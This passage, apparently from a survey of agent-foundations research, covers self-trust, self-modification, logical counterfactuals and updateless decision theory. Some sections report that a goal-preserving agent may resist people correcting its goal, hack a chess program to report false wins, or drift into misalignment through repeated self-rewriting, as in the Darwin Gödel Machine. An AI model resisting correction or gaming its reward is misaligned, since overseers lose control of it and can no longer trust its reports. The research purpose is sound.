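Soares did not accept the other objections. He reported that MIRI had tried a modular approach and found that it didn't help. A finite series of theories would work if someone needed to run such agents and could pick a large enough number, but it wouldn't resolve the underlying confusion. He argued that heuristics probably won't work well if they approximate a method that wouldn't work. Self-reference also causes trouble outside logic, as in Turing's program that does the opposite of what a checker predicts.

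There is some evidence for this last point. Christiano and others designed a system that used probabilities instead of proofs to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but it had the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. Switching to probabilities therefore doesn't remove every difficulty, though the difficulties may still be avoidable, and Soares himself expected good probabilistic methods to avoid them. The claim that obstacles to proof are automatically obstacles for practical reasoners thus had little support, even from MIRI.

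Open Philanthropy recommended a $500,000 grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its research. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced another $3.75 million over three years. According to a summary of *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), Open Philanthropy's advisers agreed that the research was unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

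Soares traced most of the dispute to two other disagreements. Compared with the advisers, he thought it would be much harder to make smarter-than-human AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more likely that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. The most capable systems of 2026 were built with deep learning and don't choose their actions by proving theorems, which counts against his second view but doesn't settle the first.

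## Trusting a successor by probability

If the Löbian obstacle comes from demanding proof, an agent might avoid it by requiring only high credence that its successor's conclusions are true. The agent would then need credences about credences, including its own, and such self-reference easily leads to contradictions.

### Credences about one's own credences

By Tarski's theorem, an expressive language can't define which of its own sentences are true. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced that Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had found a way around this. They showed that a language can contain its own probability function, as long as the reasoner never knows its credences with perfect precision.

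Write P(φ) for the reasoner's actual credence in φ, and P('φ') for the term by which the reasoner refers to that credence. The reflection principle is that, for any a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

A reasoner with a credence of 0.6 in rain is therefore certain that this credence lies between 0.59 and 0.61, and also between 0.5999 and 0.6001. But the principle never makes the reasoner certain that the credence is exactly 0.6.

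*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* applies this to the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." No credence would be stable if the reasoner knew it exactly, but the reflection principle allows a credence of 0.3, much as a logical inductor gives such sentences probabilities near their threshold. The reasoner is sure that its credence is extremely close to 0.3, and thinks there is a 0.3 chance that it is very slightly lower. The sentence is true in exactly that case, so its probability is also 0.3. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such credences exist for all sentences at once, but it doesn't provide a way to compute them.

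Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem fails when credence replaces proof. Any contradiction, such as 0 = 1, provides a counterexample. The reasoner can prove that 0 = 1 is false. If it also knows that its credences in a sentence and its negation add to 1, it can prove that its credence in 0 = 1 is below 0.9. It can then prove "if my credence in 0 = 1 is at least 0.9, then 0 = 1", because a conditional whose first half is false counts as true. If Löb's theorem held for credences, the reasoner could then prove that 0 = 1.

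The corresponding step fails for proofs. A consistent theory can refute 0 = 1, but it can't prove that it will never prove 0 = 1, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. The step works for probabilities because a high credence in a sentence excludes a high credence in its negation.

The forum post *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* identifies a drawback of this approach. Two copies of FairBot, the program that cooperates when it can prove that its opponent will, cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem. Programs that rely on credences can't use the same argument. The post proves a possible substitute for the theorem, but the proof assumes that the reasoner knows certain rules its own credences obey, and the post leaves open whether those assumptions are consistent.

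Removing the Löbian obstacle also doesn't give an agent a reason to trust itself. A reader of the 2013 announcement described an agent whose credences satisfy the reflection principle but which still chooses badly. Let G be a sentence that is true exactly when the agent's credence in it is below 0.1. The agent's credence in G is then 0.1. Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, so it is worth 9. Option B pays 5. If the agent is certain that it will choose B, its credence in choosing A is 0, and the reflection principle doesn't determine what it should expect if it chose A. It may believe that G would probably be true if it chose A. Option A then seems worth less than 5, so the agent chooses B, as it expected.

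### Trusting one's later beliefs

Logical inductors provide a positive result about self-trust, and a program can compute their credences. In the long run, a logical inductor's credence today equals the credence it expects to have later. The self-trust theorem is more specific. It concerns a sequence of sentences φₙ, one for each day n, and a later day f(n). Let pₙ be a threshold, and let sₙ be a "soft switch". The switch is 0 if the credence in φₙ on day f(n) will be at or below pₙ, and 1 if it will be above pₙ by more than a small margin. Within the margin, it rises steadily from 0 to 1. Then

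Eₙ[1(φₙ) × sₙ] ≳ pₙ × Eₙ[sₙ].

Here Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n, 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false, and ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows". Roughly, this means that

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

The inductor's current credence in a sentence, conditional on its later credence in that sentence being above 0.95, is at least about 0.95.

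For example, suppose an agent's credence in φ is 0.3 today, and it thinks there is a 0.2 chance that further calculation will raise this above 0.95. It must assign at least 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 to "φ is true and my later credence is above 0.95". This leaves at most 0.11 for φ being true without such a rise. In the 80% of cases without the rise, its credence in φ must average at most 0.11/0.8, or about 0.14.

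A betting argument shows roughly why the theorem holds. Suppose the inductor priced "φ is true and my later price for φ is above 95 cents" at 15 cents, and "my later price for φ is above 95 cents" at 20 cents. A trader could buy one share of the first sentence and sell 0.95 shares of the second, paying 15 cents and receiving 19. If the later price isn't above 95 cents, both sentences are false and the trader keeps the 4-cent difference. If it is, the trader can sell the share for more than 95 cents, which covers the 95 cents it owes. If the inductor kept making this mistake, the trader could profit without limit.

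The switch has to be soft because of paradoxical sentences. Suppose φ is true exactly when the inductor's later credence in φ is below 0.5. If that credence will be at least 0.5, then φ is false, so an inductor with this information shouldn't defer to its later credence. With the soft switch, it can recognise such cases and still trust its later beliefs in general.

The theorem covers only later beliefs, not later goals or actions. Suppose an agent that wants to protect a forest expects to become a better forecaster that wants to sell the timber. It can trust its later self's forecasts of timber prices completely and still have good reason to prevent the change. The theorem applies to the same inductor after more calculation, not to a different reasoner it might build. It holds only in the long run, so it doesn't guarantee that an agent deciding today whether to rewrite itself has sensible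 beliefs about the result.

### Trusting one's later choices

Demski and colleagues study trust in choices. They divide an agent into moments that each make one decision. One moment trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. Trust depends on which modifications are available, because an agent might reject every change on offer and still want one that isn't. A set of properties tiles if earlier moments trust later ones with respect to changes that could remove those properties. The definition can also apply to people deciding whether to trust an AI system, or to an AI system that lets people change it.

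Their agents are updateless, meaning that each takes the action it would have committed to before learning what it now knows. It is easy to show that such an agent has no motive to rewrite itself if it chooses its plan for every situation in one calculation. For example, a robot could rewire itself with a soldering iron so that it acts differently later, or it could pretend to rewire itself and plan to act differently later. If only outward behaviour affects the outcome, the two plans are equally good. But this robot works out all its later actions in advance, so the result doesn't explain how an agent could trust a decision it can't predict, as the Vingean principle requires.

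An agent that chooses one action at a time is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button, then forgets its choice, learns that this is the second round, and presses again. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mismatch pays nothing. If the agent has a credence of 0.8 that its other choice is red, it expects $4 from red and $2 from green. It therefore presses red, although always pressing green would earn it more, and this gives it a reason to rewrite itself.

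The third theorem rules out these cases and makes five assumptions about the agent and its world:

- Each rewrite changes only one other decision, and replaces it with an ordinary action and not another rewrite.
- The world doesn't reward or punish rewriting as such. Forcing a later decision to be b is worth the same as behaving identically today and learning that the decision would be b anyway.
- For any two decisions, suppose the agent leaves the second to whatever calculation would find the best pair of actions. It expects to do at least as well as it would with the best pair itself.
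- The agent is certain that the action that seems best for the second decision alone also belongs to the best pair.
- The agent is certain that it will choose whichever action has the highest expected value, even if it doesn't know which action that is.

Suppose the agent is considering a rewrite this morning that would force its decision this evening to be b. The proof compares this with leaving the evening decision open:

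1. By the second assumption, the rewrite is worth the same as some ordinary action this morning combined with b this evening.
2. That combination is worth no more than the best pair of an ordinary morning action and an evening action.
3. By the third assumption, the best pair is worth no more than the best morning action combined with "whatever evening action belongs to the best pair".
4. By the fourth assumption, this evening action is also the one that will seem best when considered alone.
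5. By the fifth assumption, the agent already knows that it will take that action, so it can drop the condition. What remains is the value of the best ordinary morning action, with the evening decision left open.

The rewrite is therefore never better than the best ordinary action. The agent infers this from how it will decide, without predicting its decision.

Demski and colleagues admit the third assumption is very strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing which move it is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. Suppose b is worth 8 and c is worth 6. The agent knows it will choose the better one this evening, but it hasn't worked out which that is and thinks each equally likely, so it might value its future choice at 7. If it is offered a rewrite that forces b, and it calculates that b is worth 8, it will prefer the rewrite.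 The third assumption excludes this by requiring the agent to value its future choice at 8 or more. This removes much of the logical uncertainty that makes trusting a successor difficult.

The proof also requires the agent to reason about its own expectations. The 2013 theory of self-referential probability could make this consistent, but it isn't computable. Limiting each rewrite to one decision is another severe restriction, since real changes to a program usually affect many. Demski and colleagues expect they can relax it, but not completely. An agent that learns from experience can't find out whether a permanent change was good, because it never observes all the consequences.

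### How errors accumulate

An agent with no motive to change its goal might still change it by mistake when rewriting itself. If each rewrite independently has a 0.1% chance of introducing an undetected fault, the chance that 1,000 rewrites introduce none is about 37%. To raise that to 99%, the risk per rewrite would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

The 37% chance of no faults changes if the faults are correlated. Suppose the same program checks every rewrite. There is a 90% chance that it is a good checker, which lets through a fault in 0.01% of rewrites, and a 10% chance that it is a poor one, which lets through a fault in 0.91%. The average is still 0.1%, so the expected number of faults in 1,000 rewrites is still one, but the chance of no faults rises to about 81%. A poor checker would let through about nine faults, so finding even one would be strong evidence that there are more.

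Faults can also cause other faults. If a fault damages the checker, later versions will accept changes that the original would have rejected. The fault rate then rises over time, so the calculation for independent rewrites underestimates the risk.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied agents that evaluate changes without error. At each step, such an agent chooses an action in the world and can also choose a new program or goal for the next step. Its choices depend on how it evaluates the future.

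Suppose an agent built to win at chess discovers a command that changes its goal so that every outcome gets the highest score. A "hedonistic" agent, which judges the future by whatever goal it will have then, uses the command. An "ignorant" agent doesn't realise that the command would affect its later moves, so it is indifferent to the command and might use it by accident. A "realistic" agent predicts that it would win fewer games after using the command. It judges this by its present goal, so it leaves its goal alone.

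Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is just as good by its original goal in the situations it actually reaches, even if it breaks ties arbitrarily. But the agent may also resist people who want to correct a badly specified goal. And although it won't change its own goal, an agent meant to win at chess might still hack the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

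Optimal choice is essential to this result. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, used the same model but let the agent make slightly worse choices. Each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the weight of rewards by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. The total from any point onwards, weighted from that point, is at most 1/(1 − γ). An ε-optimizer is an agent whose choices are worth at most ε less than the best available. If it can rewrite itself, the expected loss from step t onwards can be as large as about

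min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

A loss of size L at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹ × L at the start, so an agent that tolerates an error of ε at the start can accept a much larger loss later. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the greatest possible total is 100, and the bound grows as follows.

| Step | Upper bound on the loss from then on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 501 | 1.5 |
| 701 | 11 |
| 801 | 31 |
| 918 and later | 100 |

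An ε-optimizer that can't rewrite itself would still lose at most 0.01 at step 918. Discounting the future more heavily makes the problem arise sooner. With γ = 0.9, the greatest possible total is 10, and an agent with the same ε could lose all of it from step 67 on.

This problem differs from the slow buildup of faults over 1,000 rewrites. It could arise from a single rewrite at the start, if the new program behaves well for 917 steps and badly from then on. The agent would accept this program because the distant loss seems negligible to it.

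Agents that optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong knowledge don't deteriorate this way. If an agent's estimate of the reward is wrong by at most ε at each step, its loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), however long it runs. With the same numbers, the loss is at most 2 out of 100. The loss also doesn't grow over time for agents with inaccurate beliefs or the wrong discount factor.

Tětek and colleagues conclude that self-modification seems less dangerous for agents with these faults. However, a loss that doesn't grow can still be large. If the agent's probabilities for what it will observe next are off by up to 0.01 at each step, the bound is

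2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

which is about 99.5 out of 100. Tětek and colleagues prove that the true worst case is at least half of this. Such an agent could thus lose about half of the possible total from the start, without rewriting anything.

These are worst cases, and most slightly imperfect agents may do much better. In the model, the agent can rewrite itself however it likes, and people cannot correct it. The model also puts a fixed limit on the size of each error, whereas a real agent might usually make tiny errors and occasionally a large one. If only the discounted total matters, the rewrite lowers that total by at most ε, as judged from the start. The result is worrying mainly if designers care about the distant future and use discounting only to make the agent's calculations manageable.

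### Replacing proofs with tests

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that could rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change would increase its expected utility. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), implementing it was not feasible until capable agents based on language models arrived. The versions people then built used tests instead of proofs.

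Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proved beneficial. Giving a coding agent a new testing tool, for example, might help it or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained. Their system therefore tries out each change on a set of programming tasks.

It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that controls the model's tools and workflow. The agent can change this code but not the model. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The chosen agent examines records of its own performance, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

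Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. In SWE-bench, agents fix problems in existing Python projects, while Polyglot consists mostly of shorter tasks in several programming languages. They also tested the best agents with other language models and on the benchmark that hadn't been used to develop them.

| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
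| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini instead | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, after evolving on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, after evolving on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The improvements included editing files more precisely and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best. They also helped with other models and tasks, so they weren't specific to one benchmark. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon slowed. Progress was also worse without the archive, when each new agent had to build on the latest one. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected them.

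Test scores are noisy, so picking the highest of many tends to exaggerate the improvement. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used during its development but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The first agent solved 14.0% and 14.2%. The improvement was therefore 24.0 percentage points on the smaller test but 16.5 on the full benchmark.

Rare faults are harder to detect. Suppose a rewrite causes serious damage in one task out of 1,000. Even if the tests always detected the damage, the rewrite would have about an 82% chance of passing 200 in a row. It would take about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Tests also can't reveal a fault that appears only in situations they don't include, as with the program that behaves well for 917 steps.

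Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated self-modification could worsen misalignment over generations if the benchmarks leave out properties such as safety. They ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits, could trace every change through the archive, and found no harmful behaviour. But the system selected agents only for solving programming tasks.

A high score may not even show that an agent is good at producing better successors. Zhang and colleagues assume that it does, because rewriting an agent's code is a programming task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which instead uses a measure based on an agent's whole line of descendants. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task, leaving less opportunity to test each change before using it.

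In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents can't change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Hyperagents and Gödel Agent have fewer fixed parts, and even their procedure for making changes can change. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that this has improved performance across several fields. But an error in that procedure could affect every later rewrite. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring the opposite approach, in which a part that no rewrite can alter evaluates the rest of the system and can halt it.

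## Choosing before the thinking is finished

An agent usually has to choose, for example whether to accept a bet or approve a successor, before it has worked out everything relevant. Even if its credences are sensible, it still has to decide how long to think, how to judge acts it won't take, and whether it should always use what it works out.

### The value of a calculation

Suppose a bet pays $100 if a mathematical sentence is true and costs $100 if it is false. With a credence of 0.6 in the sentence, betting now has an expected value of $20. Settling the question first is worth $60 minus the cost of the calculation, because the bettor can decline the bet if the sentence is false. Postponing an irreversible act has the same advantage. Calculating first is therefore better if it costs less than $40.

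The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this comparison into a general rule. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes their rule, in which the value of a single computation is the expected value of the best choice after it, minus the value of the best choice now, minus whatever is lost by running it.

A search for a proof may also fail. Suppose a search costs $10, settles the question with probability q, and leaves the credence at 0.6 if it fails. Searching first is then worth 60q + 20(1 − q) − 10, which is more than $20 only if q is above 1/4. For a digit of pi, q is 1 and the cost is easy to estimate, but for an open conjecture people have to guess both.

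The rule also requires a reasonable credence. Someone with a credence of 0.99 in the same sentence expects $98 from betting now and $99 from settling the question first, so they won't pay more than $1 to check. If only 60% of such sentences are true, checking is actually worth $40 on average. Overconfidence therefore makes further thinking look less valuable than it is.

In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Pettigrew (2020) uses this kind of reasoning to explain when ignorance of logic is a fault. He too lets a thinker's possibilities include impossible worlds until calculation rules them out. I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, because someone who learns a fact can still make the choice they would have made without it. Pettigrew applies the theorem to logical facts to explain what is right about demanding logical omniscience from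 a reasoner who can think without time or effort.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) proves a limit on how many steps of thinking are worthwhile. If every step costs the same, the best policy takes, on average, no more steps than the value of complete knowledge divided by the cost of a step. In the bet, complete knowledge is worth $40, so if each step costs 50 cents, the best policy averages at most 80 steps.

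A particular run can still go on much longer. In one example, one option succeeds half the time, and another is equally likely to have a success rate of one third or two thirds. Each simulated trial of the uncertain option doubles or halves the odds that its rate is two thirds. Whenever successes and failures are equal in number, the odds return to even, and the agent should continue if each trial takes little enough computation. The best policy therefore has no fixed maximum number of trials, and it can sometimes use more computation on a decision than the decision is worth.

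Planning a whole series of calculations is difficult, so many programs treat the next step as if it were the last. Suppose settling the $100 bet takes two steps costing $5 each, and the first step reveals nothing by itself. A program that looks only one step ahead calculates no benefit from the first step and bets at once, for an expected $20. Taking both steps would bring an expected $60 minus $10 in costs, or $50. Hay and colleagues prove that this short-sighted rule errs only by stopping too early, since the best policy also continues whenever the rule does.

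Looking further ahead doesn't always help. In experiments from *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), programs that tried to predict several rounds of thinking did badly because each prediction relied on other approximate predictions.

### Thinking about how long to think

Estimating the value of a calculation also takes calculation, and so does deciding how carefully to estimate it. This regress made Savage suspect a paradox.

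Deciding how to divide limited thinking time can be as hard as the problem the thinking is meant to solve. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* gives the example of a newspaper company with limited computing time to improve its delivery routes in three cities. The company knows exactly how much each hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, it should spend three on the first city and two on the second, saving 2.5 units. With six, it should spend them all on the third city and save 4. One more hour changes the whole plan, so the company can't find the best plan by adding an hour at a time. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that no polynomial-time method solves all problems of this kind unless P = NP. The difficulty disappears if every extra hour in a city saves less than the one before.

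Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, asks whether the regress makes the idea of a best choice incoherent. In one of his examples, a person chooses between a certain $100 and a payment that is $0 if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The person could choose at once, use a calculator, or buy a book of algorithms to help choose a method. They may be unsure how well each of these would work, and may have ways of investigating that too. Lipman keeps adding such ways of investigating to the list of options. He proves that if this process goes on long enough, possibly beyond every finite stage, the list comes to contain every way of examining the options on it. The person then takes whichever option on the complete list seems best.

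This answers Savage's worry about paradox, at least within Lipman's model. It doesn't give anyone a method, because the infinite list is part of the economist's description of the person, and the person never goes through it.

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian ask which program would do best overall on a given machine in a given environment, rather than which deliberation would be best before each decision. This moves the optimising from the agent to its designer. A chess program with a simple rule for dividing its time can be the best available even if the rule is wrong for some positions, because a better rule would use up time on every move. Russell and Subramanian construct provably optimal programs for simple cases, such as an automated mail sorter. But the designer also has limited time to find the best program, as does an agent that designs its own successor.

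In practice, an imperfect answer is often enough. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that although finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, some thinking about what to compute can be better than none or than trying to do it perfectly.

### The 5 and the 10

To choose between two acts, an agent has to compare what would happen if it took each one. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask what this means for a fixed program in a deterministic world, where only one of the acts is consistent with the program's code. The comparison then needs a logical counterfactual, a claim about what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output.

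In the standard example, an agent that cares only about money chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If the agent already knows that it will take the $10, it assigns probability 0 to taking the $5. The probability of any result, given that it takes the $5, is then 0/0, which is undefined.

An agent that relies on proof can do worse and take the 5. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that knows its own code and the code of its world, which pays out the value of the bill the program takes. The program searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Löb's theorem guarantees that the program will find a proof that makes it take the 5 if it searches for long enough. Let S be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get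 0".

1. Suppose S has a proof. The program finds it and takes the 5.
2. The program then gets 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The program doesn't take the 10. A conditional whose "if" part is false counts as true, so the second half of S is true as well.
4. So if S has a proof, S is true. The program's theory can prove this by going through the first three steps.
5. By Löb's theorem, the theory therefore proves S. The program finds the proof and takes the 5.

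Every step of the reasoning is valid. "If I take the 10, I get 0" is true in the logician's sense because the program doesn't take the 10, but that is no reason to avoid the 10. A longer search doesn't correct the mistake, since it only makes the program more likely to find the proof. Demski and Garrabrant concede that their program's design favours the 5, because the program takes the 5 when it finds a suitable proof. If it acted on any proof that compared the two bills, its choice would depend on which proof it found first.

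People don't seem to have this problem. In the discussion of *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), Demski suggests that someone who knows they will take the $10 might have absurd ideas about what would make them take the $5, such as having gone blind. Those ideas do no harm because the person takes the $10 anyway, but it would be dangerous for an agent to have equally absurd ideas about the better act.

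Replacing proof with credence doesn't remove the danger. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a logical inductor in which a single trader holds most of the money. This trader bets that the agent will get 5 if it takes the 5 and 0 if it takes the 10. The bets about taking the 10 are void unless the agent takes it. The agent trusts the resulting prices and takes the 5, so only the trader's correct bets count. The trader loses no money and can do the same in every later round. A reader replied that an inductor that fully respected what it had already proved would avoid this simple case, because it is easy to prove that taking the 10 pays 10. Cases where the agent has to learn the results of its acts from experience are harder.

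### Trying the other act

One remedy is to make the agent occasionally act at random, say in 1% of its decisions. When it takes the 10 this way, it receives 10 and the misleading trader loses money, so the agent learns to take the 10 nearly every time. But in 1,000 decisions it will act at random about ten times, and one of those acts might be to shut itself off.

A more serious objection, from Garrabrant, is that acting at random can have different results from choosing. Suppose a predictor with the same beliefs as the agent adds a bonus of $100 times its probability that the agent will take the 5. An agent that takes the 5 in 99% of rounds gets 5 + 99 = $104 in those rounds. When it takes the 10 at random, it gets 10 + 99 = $109, because the predictor couldn't foresee the random choice. The agent concludes that the 10 is better and starts taking it. The predictor's probability falls to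 1%, and the agent now gets 10 + 1 = $11 in almost every round. Its experiments correctly measured the effect of taking the 10 unexpectedly, but not the effect of becoming an agent that takes the 10.

Another remedy, the "chicken rule", applies to agents that use proof. Whenever such an agent proves that it will take some act, it takes a different one. If everything it proves is true, it can never prove in advance what it will do, so it can't use its own choice to prove that the other act is worthless. Garrabrant warns that the rule was designed for a system that proves every consequence of what it has proved. A limited prover might miss "I take the 5" but find "I take the 5 and 1 + 1 = 2", which doesn't trigger the rule and can still produce the spurious proof.

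### Being unsure of oneself

An agent that keeps some credence in every act avoids dividing by zero without ever acting at random, but Soares and Fallenstein explain why it can still misjudge its acts. Suppose an agent is almost certain to take a bad act and would take the best one only if cosmic rays damaged its circuits. If it does take the best act, it is probably damaged and would pay a large sum to have itself reset. The agent's credences are reasonable, but they make the best act look expensive because they reflect the damage that would cause the act rather than the act's own effects.

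A reader of the *Decision Theory* post suggested giving each act an infinitely small chance, just enough to keep the calculation defined. Garrabrant replied with a case in which the agent has a twin with the same code, and both get nothing if they take different bills. Even if the agent ignores proofs about its own choice, it can still find a spurious proof that its twin takes the 5, so taking the 10 would seem to pay nothing. The reader answered that no such proof would exist, because the twin would have the same tiny chance of doing something else. Garrabrant also gave a reply that is harder to answer, which is that a designer who guarantees that the agent's private randomness affects nothing else in the world has already decided what stays fixed when the act changes, and that was the question to be solved.

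The standard causal theory of choice has an explicit rule for evaluating an act, which is to hold fixed everything the act doesn't cause and work out the results. This rule handles the two bills easily, but Soares and Fallenstein object that it ignores logical connections. Suppose two identical programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If p is the chance that the other program cooperates, cooperating seems worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so the causal theory recommends defecting. But this calculation holds p fixed while the agent's own choice varies, even though the programs can't choose differently from each other. Many decision theorists accept the recommendation anyway, because neither choice causes the other.

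### Impossible worlds and agents that predict themselves

In Pettigrew's framework of impossible worlds, an agent that hasn't finished tracing its own code can treat both taking the 10 and taking the 5 as possible, so both conditional probabilities are defined. But Pettigrew designed the framework for learning, not for this problem, and it requires only that each world make every relevant sentence true or false. A world where the agent takes the 10 and gets nothing meets that requirement as well as one where it gets 10. Also, once the agent has finished tracing its code, it has ruled out every world in which it takes any action other than the one its code produces. An account of logical counterfactuals needs a reason to prefer one impossible world to another, and nobody has a generally accepted one.

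In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. In most models, a learning agent has beliefs about an environment that doesn't include the agent. These agents instead have beliefs about whole universes that contain them, and they learn about themselves and their surroundings together. Such an agent can reason that a program similar to itself will probably behave similarly. It cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma because its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

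The agents' predictions are sure to become accurate if the true universe is among those they consider. This is hard to ensure because the universe contains other agents that are also predicting them. Meulemans and colleagues ensure it with a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. No real computer could run the resulting agents, so they avoid logical uncertainty instead of coping with it.

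Accurate predictions also don't solve the problem of the two bills. The main guarantee is that each agent ends up responding nearly optimally to its own beliefs. That alone doesn't seem to rule out an agent that always takes the 5 and believes it would get nothing by taking the 10. Such an agent correctly predicts everything that happens to it.

An agent can also lose money by treating its own acts as evidence. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an investing program that assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the program perfectly. The researcher will send a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or if there is a scandal and it won't. Once the message arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so the program expects to lose $100 million by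 paying and $150 million by refusing, and it pays. But a program that pays will get the message whenever there is no scandal, so it loses about $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for a program that refuses. A program that chose its policy before the message came would refuse.

### Counterfactual mugging

Choosing a policy in advance can also mean paying when refusing looks better. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45, and refusing has an expected value of $0. Once the agent has seen heads, paying loses $10 and gains nothing. An updateless agent still pays, because it would have committed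 to paying before the toss.

In the logical version, a remote digit of pi replaces the coin. If the digit is odd, Omega asks for $10. If it is even, Omega pays $100 if the agent would have paid after seeing a calculation that gave an odd result. Omega can find this out by simulating the agent and showing it a false result. Before anyone calculates the digit, the agent's credence that it is odd is 0.5, and a policy of paying seems worth $45, as in the coin version. Then the agent calculates the digit and finds that it is odd.

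The case for paying is now weaker, because a coin might have landed the other way but the digit could never have been even. But if Omega repeats the offer 1,000 times with different digits, about half will be even, and an agent that always pays will gain about 500 × 100 − 500 × 10 = $45,000. An agent that calculates each digit and refuses will gain nothing. Over many rounds, an agent can therefore justify always paying without caring about impossible worlds, whereas in a single round with an odd digit, the benefit exists only in a world that the agent has proved impossible.

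The example also shows how a free calculation can be harmful. If the agent knows that it will refuse to pay if it calculates the digit and will pay if it doesn't, learning the digit reduces its expected gain from $45 to nothing. Wolfgang Schwarz describes a similar exception to Good's theorem. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box without the smaller sum beside it. An agent that looks inside first will take both whatever it sees, so a predictor who foresees this leaves the box empty. An agent that treats its acts as evidence therefore prefers not to look. Ahmed and Salow conclude in *Don't Look Now* that looking first is rational only as a way to make one's act depend on the answer to a question.

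Garrabrant argues that such cases are common and gives poker as an example. Behaving differently with good and bad cards reveals which ones a player holds, so players sometimes have to play a hand in a way that looks wrong for those cards. In his formal version, an agent learns whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1, then takes a $5 or $10 bill. When the bit is 1, it also gets a large bonus if a predictor expects it to take the $5 when the bit is 0. With a bonus of $100, the best policy is to take the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1, which is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 110 = $57.50 on average. A logical inductor that judges each act separately learns to take the $10 every time and gets only $10. Before it learned the bit, it would have wanted to rewrite itself to use the better policy, so its way of choosing doesn't tile.

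### A starting point that isn't worth trusting

An updateless agent must judge its policies using earlier beliefs. A Bayesian agent can use its prior for this, but a logical inductor has nothing comparable, because its early prices, which Demski and colleagues call a "terrible" starting point, can be almost anything.

Suppose the inductor arbitrarily priced "the digit is odd" at 0.95 on the first day. At that price, a policy of paying would have been worth 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 10 = −$4.50, so the agent refuses. If the price was 0.5, it pays. Worse, an early price of 0.5 for "2 + 2 = 5" would make the agent give up $10 today to benefit in a world where 2 + 2 = 5.

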